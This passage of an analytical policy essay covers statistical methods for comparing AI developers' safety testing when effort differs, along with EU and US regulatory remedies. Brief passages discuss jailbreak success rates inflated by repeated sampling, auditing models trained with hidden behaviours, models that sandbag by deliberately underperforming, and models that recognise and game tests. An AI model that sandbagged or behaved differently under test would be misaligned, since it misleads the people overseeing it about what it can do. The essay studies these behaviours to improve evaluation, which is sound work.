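Good testing also does less for safety if companies ignore the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response, such as a new safeguard that the company attributed to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of a wider group of 211 findings,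 and only one of those 40 led to binding action.

The 86% figure probably overstates how often companies do nothing, since a company that quietly fixed a problem would count as not having responded. This way of counting would also make companies that credit outside testers look more responsive than companies that made the same repairs without announcing them. Still, a company that wanted recognition for fixing a published problem could easily have announced the fix, but in most cases no company did.

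## How can a comparison be corrected for unequal effort?

Comparisons of hospitals have the same problem. Blood clots are a common complication of surgery, and many US bodies report each hospital's clot rate as a measure of its quality. But clots often cause no symptoms, so a hospital that scans more patients finds more of them. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis* cites a study of trauma patients who had weekly ultrasound scans. Doctors hadn't suspected 86% of the clots the scans found.

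*Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) used Medicare records of 954,926 surgical patients from 2,786 hospitals. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. The quarter that scanned most did 167 scans and recorded 13.5 clots. Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave preventive treatment slightly more often than those with the fewest (95.5% against 93.3%), yet they recorded more clots (6.4 against 4.8 per 1,000). A patient who chose a hospital by its recorded clot rate would therefore often have avoided the better ones.

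A year later, Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates*, repeated the analysis with more detailed clinical records. A hospital's clot rate depended mainly on how much it scanned, and no other hospital characteristic had a significant effect. They advised against using the measure for public reporting or setting hospitals' pay.

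The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) kept the measure anyway. The version in AHRQ's *PSI 12 Perioperative Pulmonary Embolism or Deep Vein Thrombosis Rate* (2025) covers clots in the lungs and in the larger veins of the upper leg. Leaving out smaller clots probably reduces the bias, because only a scan is likely to find them. AHRQ still includes the measure in its combined patient-safety score. Most other US clot measures track the care patients receive, according to *Venous thromboembolism performance measurement in the United States* (Braun, Kolbusz and colleagues, 2024). These measures don't depend on scanning, but hospitals can game them, for example by adding to a patient's records after discharge.

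Dividing the number of clots found by the number of scans overcorrects for unequal effort. The hospitals that scanned least found about 16 clots per 100 scans and those that scanned most found about 8, so the ranking reverses and the hospitals that scanned most look safest. This happens because doctors tend to scan the most suspicious cases first, so extra scans are less likely to find a clot. Dividing an AI developer's findings by its testing hours would favour heavy testers for the same reason.

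### Rates and upper bounds

A developer with no findings may look safest, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of probes. Suppose developer A makes 300 probes and finds nothing, while developer B makes 30,000 and gets two harmful responses. If A's model gives a harmful response at a true rate p, the chance of 300 clean probes is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. When there are no findings in n probes, it is close to

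3 / n

which is 1% for A. With one, two or three findings, the 3 becomes 4.7, 6.3 or 7.8. B's upper bound is therefore 6.3/30,000, or about 0.02%. A would need about 14,000 clean probes to match it.

A's clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than B's record. A's model may still be safer, because its true rate could be zero and B's can't be. The bounds measure how much danger each developer has ruled out.

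They also assume that the probes are independent and that both developers sampled the same kinds of request. Suppose B's 30,000 probes are really 300 prompts repeated 100 times each. A standard formula for the number of independent probes they are worth is

n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where k is the number of repeats per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.1, the 30,000 probes are worth about 2,750. If it is 0.5, they are worth about 600, and most of B's apparent advantage in testing has gone.

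### Making success rates comparable

Two developers can publish attack success rates for their models that measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from jailbreak research. One study reported that its new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older method on 31%, but it sampled 392 responses per request for the new method and only one for the old. A request with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

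Chouldechova and colleagues asked one of Meta's Llama 2 models harmful questions without a jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers increased. At least one attempt worked for 83% of the questions. Another study had reported 88% for the best specialised jailbreak on the same model, although it used a slightly different grader. Much of that jailbreak's apparent strength may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

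An average success rate for one attempt isn't enough to calculate the rate for ten. If every request has a 20% chance of working, at least one of ten attempts will succeed for 89% of requests, but if a fifth of the requests always work and the rest never do, the rate will stay at 20%. In experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, the success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% at most settings, while the rate for 49 attempts rose as the answers became more random. Converting one developer's rate to match another's number of attempts therefore requires the results for each request.

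Grading errors are easier to correct. Let t be the share of real successes that the grader catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

t × α + f × (1 − α)

so the true rate is

α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

In an example from the same paper, two models each have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that t and f are 76% and 16% for the first model and 90% and 30% for the second. With these values, the formula corrects both measured rates to 50%.

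The correction works only if people have checked enough of each model's responses to estimate t. FAR.AI's samples for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were too small for that. With a small sample, the formula can produce a negative rate.

### Comparing searches at equal effort

For open-ended searches, testers can plot the number of distinct problems found against the number of probes. The curve rises steeply while they are finding common problems and flattens when only rare ones are left. An observer can then compare two developers at the same number of probes, even if one of them ran many more.

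A developer with good logs doesn't need to have recorded the curve as it went. If a problem turned up in c of n probes, the chance that it would have turned up in a random subset of m probes is about

1 − (1 − m/n)^c

Adding up these chances gives the expected number of problems in the smaller search. Suppose developer A made 10,000 probes and found 60 problems, of which 30 turned up once, 10 twice and 20 ten times each. Developer B made 2,000 probes and found 25. If A had made only 2,000 probes, it would have found about 0.2 × 30 + 0.36 × 10 + 0.89 × 20, or 27. A's count, which is more than twice B's, would therefore be nearly the same as B's at equal effort.

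The problems that turned up only once also give an idea of how many remain. Testers came close to missing each of them, so they probably did miss others like them. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, took this reasoning from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species live in a forest from those in a sample. Let S be the number of problems found, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. The chance that the next probe reveals something new is about f₁/n, which statisticians call the Good-Turing estimate. The Chao1 formula estimates the total number of problems as roughly

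S + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

| | A, 10,000 probes | A, if it had stopped at 2,000 | B, 2,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct problems found | 60 | About 27 | 25 |
| Seen exactly once | 30 | About 15 | 15 |
| Seen exactly twice | 10 | About 6 | 4 |
| Chance that the next probe finds a new one | 0.30% | 0.73% | 0.75% |
| Estimated total | 105 | 44 | 53 |

A's estimated total rises from 44 at 2,000 probes to 105 at 10,000, although the model is the same. When many problems are rare, Chao1 is closer to a minimum than to a best guess, and that minimum rises as the search goes on. Comparing A's 105 with B's 53 would therefore bring back some of the bias the formula seemed to remove. At equal effort the estimates are 44 for A and 53 for B, which are too close to rank the models when so few problems turned up twice.

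Böhme tested the approach on fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of semi-random inputs to software to make it fail. After 12 hours and 64 million inputs, a fuzzer had found 4,944 different paths through the code of an image library, and the estimated total was about 6,370. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. The early estimate was about 18% higher than the later one, even though it was based on far more data than any AI tester is likely to have.

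A flat curve can also be misleading. Ten minutes into the same experiment, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the library's code, and a similar formula predicted that it would reach 71.7% after another five minutes. It reached 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to the fuzzer adapting its inputs to what it has already found. A new jailbreak technique could cause a similar jump in a developer's curve. The time since the last discovery is an even worse guide, because estimates based on it swung by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds. A developer's assurance that its testers found nothing new in the final week is therefore weak evidence that little remains to be found.

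Even when testers find nothing harmful, the Good-Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose an error, as *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains. In a day, the fuzzer ran 125 million inputs through the image library without a crash, and 95 paths appeared only once. The chance of a crash on the next input was therefore at most about 8 in 10 million. To do this with a language model, testers would need to agree on how to sort its responses into kinds, and the bound would depend on how finely they sorted them.

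All these estimates cover only what the same search method could eventually find. A team that only types prompts in English may see its curve flatten completely and still not know what further training or better tools would reveal.

### Using two independent teams

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two teams testing the same model can do something similar. Suppose the first team finds n₁ problems, the second finds n₂, and m appear on both lists. The first team found m of the second team's n₂ problems, so its chance of finding any given problem is about m/n₂. Dividing n₁ by this chance gives the total:

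N = n₁ × n₂ / m

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the first team | 24 | 10 |
| Found by the second team | 20 | 8 |
| Found by both | 16 | 2 |
| Known problems | 28 | 16 |
| Estimated total, simple formula | 30 | 40 |
| Estimated total, Chapman formula | 30 | 32 |
| Rough 95% range | 28 to 33 | 16 to 55 |

A has more known problems, but B seems to have more in total, because B's teams hardly overlapped and so probably missed a lot. This reversal is fragile. The simple formula tends to give too high an answer when the overlap is small. Chapman's version,

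(n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

reduces the gap from ten problems to two. The ranges, which use the standard error of Chapman's formula and start no lower than the number of known problems, show that B's total could easily be smaller than A's.

A single decision about B's lists could also change the ranking. If the teams decided that one more pair of reports described the same problem, m would be 3 and the simple formula would give about 27, which is less than A's 30. Christey and Martin found that such decisions often differ between databases. The figures do support the more modest conclusion that A's teams have probably found most of what they could find and B's teams may not have.

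The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be true of AI models. Suppose a model has 20 easy problems, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 80 hard ones, each with a 2% chance. Each team will find about 20 problems and they will share about 16, so the formula will give a total of about 24, when the true number is 100. The two lists overlap so much because both teams found most of the easy problems and missed almost all the hard ones.

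Galea Curmi and Wilde's searches for software flaws show how large this error can be. Two runs of the same model found many of the same flaws. If both runs found equally many, the two-team formula would imply from this overlap that the pair had found 78% to 99% of all the flaws, depending on the model. But the best pair of runs found only 60.4% of the confirmed flaws. Two runs of one model tend to miss the same things, as two teams may if they use the same published jailbreaks or the same AI agent.

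Teams can also be too different. If one developer's teams both study biology, while another developer has one team study biology and the other study hacking, the second developer's teams will share few findings and the formula will greatly overstate how much they missed. The two teams in each pair therefore need the same assignment.

### Planting known problems

An evaluator can measure detection probability directly by hiding problems in a model and counting how many the testers find. If they find a share d of the planted problems and R real ones, the estimated number of real problems is R/d. Suppose developer A's testers find 16 of 20 planted problems and 24 real ones, while developer B's find 8 of 20 and 15 real ones. The estimates are 30 real problems for A and about 38 for B.

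But twenty planted problems are too few to support that ranking. A's detection probability could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, and B's from 19% to 64%, so the totals range from about 25 to 43 for A and from about 23 to 79 for B. With 100 planted problems and the same detection rates, the ranges would still overlap, at 27 to 34 for A and 30 to 50 for B.

Researchers have begun to build the models that such tests need. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an AI agent that questions them to try to find the hidden behaviour. The agent didn't always make good use of tools that could reveal the right answer. A list of a team's tools could therefore overstate what the team would find, so evaluators should measure the detection probability of the whole team. The 56 models share only 14 behaviours, so they provide less evidence than 56 unrelated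 problems would.

Hidden abilities are harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one group of researchers trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second group couldn't reliably identify them. Better prompts didn't dependably bring out the hidden abilities, but training did, even with a single correct demonstration of the test task. Training sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't deliberately underperforming, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model had been.

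That is a serious flaw in a lie detector, but it matters less when comparing abilities. If every developer trained its model on the test task before measuring it, the scores would be closer to what each model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier performance. But the experiment was small, so even if the second group had classified all five models correctly, its true accuracy could have been as low as about 55%.

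The larger uncertainty is whether planted problems resemble natural ones. A behaviour that researchers deliberately train into a model may leave traces that a natural one doesn't, which would make d too high. Developers could also have their testers practise on published examples, which could improve their ability to find planted problems without helping them find natural ones.

### Modelling the gap between tests and true ability

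Counts treat all problems alike, but regulators often want to know whether a model has crossed a particular threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this by placing danger on a single scale. A model's true level is y, and testers report the highest level they detect. How thoroughly they test each level is its sensitivity, k. If k is the same at every level, the chance that they miss a crossing of the threshold y* is

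e^(−k × (y − y*))

and the level they report is on average about 1/k too low. A developer with a sensitivity of 2 would understate its model's danger by half a level, and one with a sensitivity of 0.5 by two levels. If the two had identical models, the more thorough developer's would therefore appear about one and a half levels more dangerous. An observer who knew both sensitivities could correct for this by adding 1/k to each reported level.

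Where developers direct their effort matters as much as the total. Bova and colleagues give an example with two developers, a ten-level scale and a threshold at level 5. The less sensitive developer had just under a 10% chance of never noticing that the threshold had been crossed. That chance rose to 40% when they assumed that neither developer tested much above level 6. Even the other developer, with four times the sensitivity below that level, then had a chance of about 10%. A company can run very many tests and still be likely to miss the most dangerous abilities if most of its tests are for moderate dangers.

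The numbers in these examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured k for a real developer. The model also assumes that tests never give false alarms and that all dangers fit on one scale, although an AI system may be excellent at hacking and poor at biology. The model is more useful for deciding where to add tests than for correcting published results.

### Effort has no single unit

Most of these methods need a measure of effort, but developers spend effort in different forms. Suppose developer A used 1,000 hours of experts' time and 10,000 hours on a computer chip, developer B used 200 hours of experts' time and 100,000 hours on a chip, and each found 30 problems. If an expert costs $100 an hour and a chip $2, A spent $120,000 and B spent $220,000, so A spent less per problem. If an expert costs $300 an hour instead, A spent $320,000 and B spent $260,000, so B spent less per problem.

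Searches that cost the same can also find different things. An automated attack can try a million variations of a prompt, while a virologist can recognise that a harmless-looking answer solves a difficult step. An observer can repeat the comparison with several plausible prices for each kind of search and see whether the ranking changes, but it is usually better to compare expert searches only with other expert searches, and automated searches only with other automated ones.

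The two-team method and planted problems estimate detection probability from results, so nobody has to decide how many chip-hours equal an hour of a virologist's time.

### When testers search harder because they suspect danger

Early signs of danger often lead a company to test more, which the examples so far have not taken into account. Suppose A's model has 40 problems and B's has 20, and each problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing up in any probe. A sees an alarming early result and makes 4,000 probes, while B stops at 1,000. A will find about 39 problems and B about 13. That is about 10 per 1,000 probes for A and 13 for B, so dividing by effort makes the more dangerous model look safer.

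In this example, the detection formula would recover the right totals because the chance per probe is known. Errors in a statistical comparison of many developers can be harder to notice. If companies always search in proportion to early warning signs, two models that received the same effort looked equally worrying at the start. Holding effort constant would then remove much of the real difference between dangerous and safe models, along with the distortion from unequal testing. The hospital figures are ambiguous in the same way, because hospitals that scan more may have had more patients with symptoms, even after the adjustment for risk.

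Low suspicion can also be self-confirming. *Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Cirrhotic Patients* reports clots in 7.1% of 798 intensive-care patients at a hospital where doctors tested only the patients they suspected. Two studies elsewhere, which scanned patients on a regular schedule, found clots in the veins of 23.6% and 33%. Differences in treatment may explain some of the gap, since only 61% of patients in the study with the highest rate received preventive care. But the researchers warn that doctors may have tested patients with liver disease less often because they thought clots were unlikely in them, which would make clots seem rarer in those patients than they were. Similarly, a developer that assumes its model is poor at biology may run only a few quick tests, find little and take this as confirmation.

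To correct for unequal effort, every developer can run the same set of searches on every model, with the set chosen before anyone sees the early results. Testers can still follow up anything suspicious, but they should record those findings separately, with the reason for the extra search. An observer can then compare developers on the fixed searches and use the follow-up work to understand each model. However, a fixed set small enough to run on every model will miss very rare problems, so comparisons of those still depend on follow-up work, which some developers do more thoroughly than others.

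### When to give a range

The chance of detecting a problem is usually unknown, so it is more honest to try several plausible values than to give a single corrected number. The table uses the example of two developers, one that made 200 probes and reported 18 problems and another that made 3,000 probes and reported 95. It shows how many problems each model would have in total if every problem were equally easy to find.

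| Chance that one probe reveals a given problem | Developer with 200 probes | Developer with 3,000 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 37 | 95 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 100 | About 100 |
| 1 in 3,000 | About 280 | About 150 |

The lightly tested model could have fewer than half as many problems as the other or nearly twice as many. Without more information, an observer should not rank them, and should report about 37 to 280 problems for the lightly tested model and 95 to 150 for the other. Even these ranges are too narrow if some problems are much harder to find than others.

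Better evidence about detection can show which model has more problems, even if some uncertainty remains. If tests with planted problems showed that the chance of detection was between 1 in 300 and 1 in 600 for both developers, the estimated totals would be about 37 to 64 for the lightly tested model and 95 or 96 for the thoroughly tested one. The thoroughly tested model would have more problems throughout that range, so its higher count would reflect a real difference.

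## What can regulators require, and what would it achieve?

Better evidence about detection would narrow those ranges, but developers hold most of it. Regulators can require developers to share that evidence, require them to test more, or do some of the testing themselves. So far, the European Union has the most detailed rules on testing effort, California and New York require summaries, and the White House has obtained promises from developers.

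### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risks, which include help with biological weapons, large-scale hacking and loss of human control. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, gives them a way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must satisfy the Act another way. The table shows what signatories agree to, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

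| Subject | What signatories agree to |
|---|---|
| Elicitation | Use at least state-of-the-art methods, and match both the skill of likely misusers and the tools that real users will have |
| Staff | Combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a PhD or three years' relevant work |
| Time | Allow enough to design, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days suits most of them |
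| Computing power | Provide "adequate" budgets for long runs, parallel runs and repeats |
| Engineering | Provide enough support to find software bugs and refusals that lower scores |
| Access | Give testers the version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate |
| Outside evaluators | Use them, unless the model is about as safe as an accepted one or an early search finds nobody qualified |

Most of these duties depend on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate". The 20 business days are only an example, and they measure calendar time. One tester working eight-hour days would put in 160 hours over that period, and ten would put in 1,600.

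The Code is more precise about security. One kind of attacker that developers must protect their models from is a group of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. Testers have to match misusers' elicitation, and a similar description of those misusers would let an inspector check whether the testers' search had been large enough.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report on its tests. The report covers the results, the elicitation methods, the resources that testers had and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office could therefore compare developers' testing efforts fairly well. The public gets only a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The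 Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with the elicitation duty, but outsiders can base such comparisons only on what each company has chosen to publish.

The Commission can enforce these obligations with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Since August 2026 it has also been able to test models itself. The Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows testing to judge compliance when a developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Detailed rules for these evaluations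 took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

These powers do not require the Commission to test every developer's models in the same way. If it tests only the models that worry it, its results will be useful for enforcement but will repeat the problem of testing the most suspected models hardest.

### American laws and promises

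California's SB 53 applies its main disclosure duties to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They don't have to publish testers' hours, attempts or token limits, so a developer could comply by running one quick test and truthfully reporting that it found nothing. The law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without outside verification the state may enforce the law only in fairly extreme cases.

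New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires almost the same summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version with a yearly independent audit, which the final text leaves out. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Breaking their own safety framework counts as a violation, which gives developers a reason not to promise a specific number of testing hours.

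Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, California within 15 days and New York within 72 hours. The definitions cover deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. The intrusions during Irregular's tests don't clearly fit any of these. The deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that never reviews its transcripts may have nothing to report. The states will publish only anonymised totals, so the public won't be able to compare developers even if the reports are complete.

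The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The published terms don't specify how much testing the standards must require, so the six companies could all comply while doing very different amounts of testing.

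### Five possible remedies

A regulator can try to change how much a developer searches, how likely each probe is to detect a problem, or how likely the developer is to publish what it finds.

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum effort | Very low search | Differences above the minimum, and selective publication |
| Effort reported beside every result | Selective publication; readers can adjust for search | Low search itself |
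| Common test by a public body | Search and publication, and some differences in detection | Rare problems, and models that recognise the test |
| Reduced penalties for self-reported problems | Reasons to avoid searching or publishing | Differences in how companies respond |
| Missing evidence counts against the developer | Reasons to avoid searching or publishing | Poor tests that look thorough |

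### A minimum amount of testing

Medicine already has minimums of this kind. Under ICH E1, an international guideline from 1994, about 1,500 people should normally have taken a new drug for long-term use before it is approved. If none of them has a particular side effect, its rate is probably below about 1 in 500. But if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is only a 14% chance that any of the 1,500 will have it. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval. A minimum amount of AI testing would similarly catch common problems but miss most rare ones.

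Developers could pad their hours by assigning inexperienced staff or running thousands of near-copies of a weak prompt. Random samples would expose crude padding but could miss smaller amounts. Five random samples would all look genuine only about 3% of the time if half of a developer's runs were worthless, but 59% of the time if a tenth were, so the AI Office would need to use its right to ask for more samples. A better minimum would require the testing team to find a set share of many realistic planted problems, because padding its hours would not help it find them.

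EU law limits how much testing a regulator can demand. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that a required test must provide useful information about the risk, be the least burdensome of the equally effective options, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. Several of the authors work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity.

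One proposal is for developers to start with cheap tests and run expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. For hacking, a developer might start with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. If the model succeeds, the developer would move on to BountyBench, which is more realistic, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws and costs more to run.

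Testing in steps is a sensible way to save money, but it depends on good elicitation at the first step, because a poorly prompted model may fail an easy test. It also deliberately gives more testing to models that look more dangerous. To keep the results comparable, developers would have to report which steps each model completed and compare models only on the steps they all completed.

Fixed costs are harder on small companies. A $5 million testing programme would take 0.05% of revenue at a developer with sales of $10 billion, but 10% at one with sales of $50 million. Mougan and colleagues accept that the burden should depend partly on a company's capacity, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

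California exempts smaller developers from the risk summaries. The Code still requires small companies to elicit capabilities well, but lets them write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. The Code's approach is better for safety if the AI Office actually provides that help. Even a short report should include the number of attempts and hours, which take little effort to record.

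### Reporting effort beside every result

For each test, including those that found nothing, a developer could state next to the result which version it tested, how many people worked on the test and for how long, how many attempts the model had and what its token limit was. This would let readers compare results at equal effort, though it wouldn't make anyone search harder.

Since 2007, American law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to register them and publish the results, good or bad. For years many sponsors reported late or not at all, and regulators very rarely fined them. Registration still helped, because outsiders could see which results were missing. AI developers could likewise register important tests with a regulator before running them, which would make it harder to drop a bad result unnoticed.

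New York may not need another law to require developers to report their testing effort. The RAISE Act allows the responsible state office to consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, and this one seems to qualify.

The most serious objection to publishing details of elicitation is that they can help people misuse a model. An attacker could use a prompt that worked, or the training examples that brought out a hidden ability. Testing hours and token limits reveal far less, so developers could publish those and give the methods only to the regulator. The Code currently puts both in the confidential report.

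Some effort figures are sensitive. If a developer announces that experts broke its safeguards in seven hours, attackers learn that it is possible and roughly how long it takes. The developer could delay publishing the figure until it has fixed the weakness, or publish a range such as "under 10 hours" or "10 to 100 hours". Ranges would still show the largest differences between companies. Delays need a limit, and the Code already limits how long a developer can delay findings from outside evaluators who test released models, normally to 30 business days.

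### A common test run by a public body

A public body could go further than the shared outside tests described earlier by making participation compulsory, so that a developer expecting a bad result couldn't withdraw. It could also publish every score on the same day.

The main weakness of public testing is that a product may behave differently when it is being tested, as happened with car emissions. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official test. The cars passed in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. Because AI models can also recognise tests, a public tester would need private tasks that change often, and records of real use to compare with the test results.

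The AI Office would also need enough staff to run a common test. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk obligations. A unit of that size could probably run a moderate set of tests on each company's best model, but not repeat every developer's search for rare problems. A common test is most useful as a fixed point of comparison, and developers would still have to search widely themselves.

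### Lower penalties for problems that developers report

A small reduction wouldn't be enough to make searching worthwhile. Suppose an incident carries a fine F, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering it if the developer doesn't search. Not searching then costs 0.1F on average. If the regulator reduces the fine by a share d for self-reported incidents, searching and reporting costs

(1 − d) × F

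which is less than 0.1F only if the reduction is more than 90%. The cost of the search raises that figure further.

The EPA's audit policy reduces fines enough to pass this test. The EPA waives the whole punitive part of a fine if a company finds the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, and 75% of it if the company finds the violation another way. The company normally has to report the violation within 21 days and correct it within 60, and may still have to pay back what it saved by breaking the rule. But the comparison of 551 companies showed that they used the policy mostly for violations of reporting rules and less for serious violations.

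Aviation has a similar scheme, in which NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems since 1976. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the case involves an accident or a crime. The scheme has received well over a million reports and has led to many safety alerts. But NASA warns that the reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. Leniency would probably also lead AI developers to report more problems without making their counts comparable.

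Leniency could also excuse negligence. A company might run a dangerous test carelessly, report the damage and pay no fine. To prevent this, a regulator can reduce the fine for the incident but keep a separate one for carelessness, such as failing to check whether a test network was connected to the internet. It can also follow the EPA in refusing leniency for repeated violations and those that cause serious harm. However, excluding serious harm removes the reward for searching in the cases that matter most. Leniency is therefore best suited to near misses and minor incidents, with compulsory reporting for severe ones.

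A higher fine for developers that didn't search would strengthen the incentive. If that fine were three times as high, not searching would cost 0.3F, and any fine reduction above 70% would make reporting cheaper. Pfaff and Sanchirico doubted that regulators could observe how hard a firm had looked, but compulsory effort reports would give them something to check.

Current AI rules offer little of this. The Code says that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but it doesn't guarantee a lower fine. New York penalizes developers for failing to report an incident rather than for having one, so a developer risks less there by reporting honestly but still gains nothing by searching.

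### Counting missing evidence against the developer

Developers currently benefit from uncertainty if they can release a model because nobody has shown it to be dangerous. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes requiring developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that they elicited the model's full ability. Outside experts would review the list, and if the justification was inadequate, the developer would have to stop developing a high-risk system.

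The developer in the earlier cost example expected to lose $3 million by not testing and $10 million by testing and acting on the result. If a regulator required the $60 million of safeguards and delay for any untested model, not testing would cost $60 million and testing would still cost $10 million, so the developer would test. Hiding a bad result wouldn't help, because the developer would have no evidence to show and would face the same requirement. This works only if having no evidence costs the developer at least as much as a bad result.

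The EU has applied a "no data, no market" rule to chemicals since 2007. Companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year generally have to register it with safety data, and the requirements increase with the tonnage. The rule produced data on thousands of substances, but regulators later found that many files lacked required information, so they had to check the quality of the evidence as well as whether companies had submitted it.

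Missing evidence doesn't show that a model is dangerous, so a strict version of the rule could block harmless products. It might block every advanced model. Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody currently knows how to justify assuming that testers have drawn out everything a model could do on its own. They accept that development might have to stop as a result, but few governments are likely to agree.

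A regulator could instead make the consequence of weak testing depend on which capability was poorly tested. A developer with weak biology tests might have to keep its biology safeguards on, while one with weak tests of autonomous behaviour might have to limit what its agents can do without supervision. The Code contains a mild version of this. Signatories must leave a safety margin for possible under-elicitation and allow for extra uncertainty if they couldn't find an outside evaluator.

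### The remedies applied to two developers

Suppose developers A and B have identical models. Each model has 40 problems, and each problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing up in any probe. A makes 3,000 probes and publishes everything it finds. B makes 200 and publishes half of what it finds.

| Rule | Problems published by or about A | Problems published by or about B |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 38 | About 4 |
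| Minimum of 1,000 probes | 38 | About 13 |
| All results published with effort | 38 from 3,000 probes | About 7 from 200 probes |
| Common test of 500 probes, results only | About 16 | About 16 |
| Leniency, if B responds with 1,000 probes and full reporting | 38 | About 25 |
| Safeguards required unless 1,500 probes and all results are published | 38 | About 31 |

The minimum number of probes triples B's count, but B still looks much safer because it hides half its findings. If B meets the minimum with near-identical probes that are worth only 300 independent ones, it will publish about 5 findings. The leniency figure is a guess about how B would respond to the minimum, and B might not change its behaviour at all.

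Requiring developers to report their testing effort leaves the largest gap between the raw counts, 38 for A and 7 for B, but lets a reader see that the gap comes from unequal testing. A would also have found about 7 problems if it had run only 200 probes, as B did. The reader still wouldn't know about the other 33 problems in B's model, so a regulator concerned with safety as well as comparison would also want B to search more.

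Now suppose B's model has 80 problems, twice as many as A's. With no rule, B would publish about 7 and look more than five times safer than A. With effort reporting, a reader could compare B's 14 or 15 problems with the 7 that A would have found with the same number of probes, though chance could explain some of that difference. The common test would find about 31 problems in B's model and 16 in A's, which is much stronger evidence that B's model is worse.
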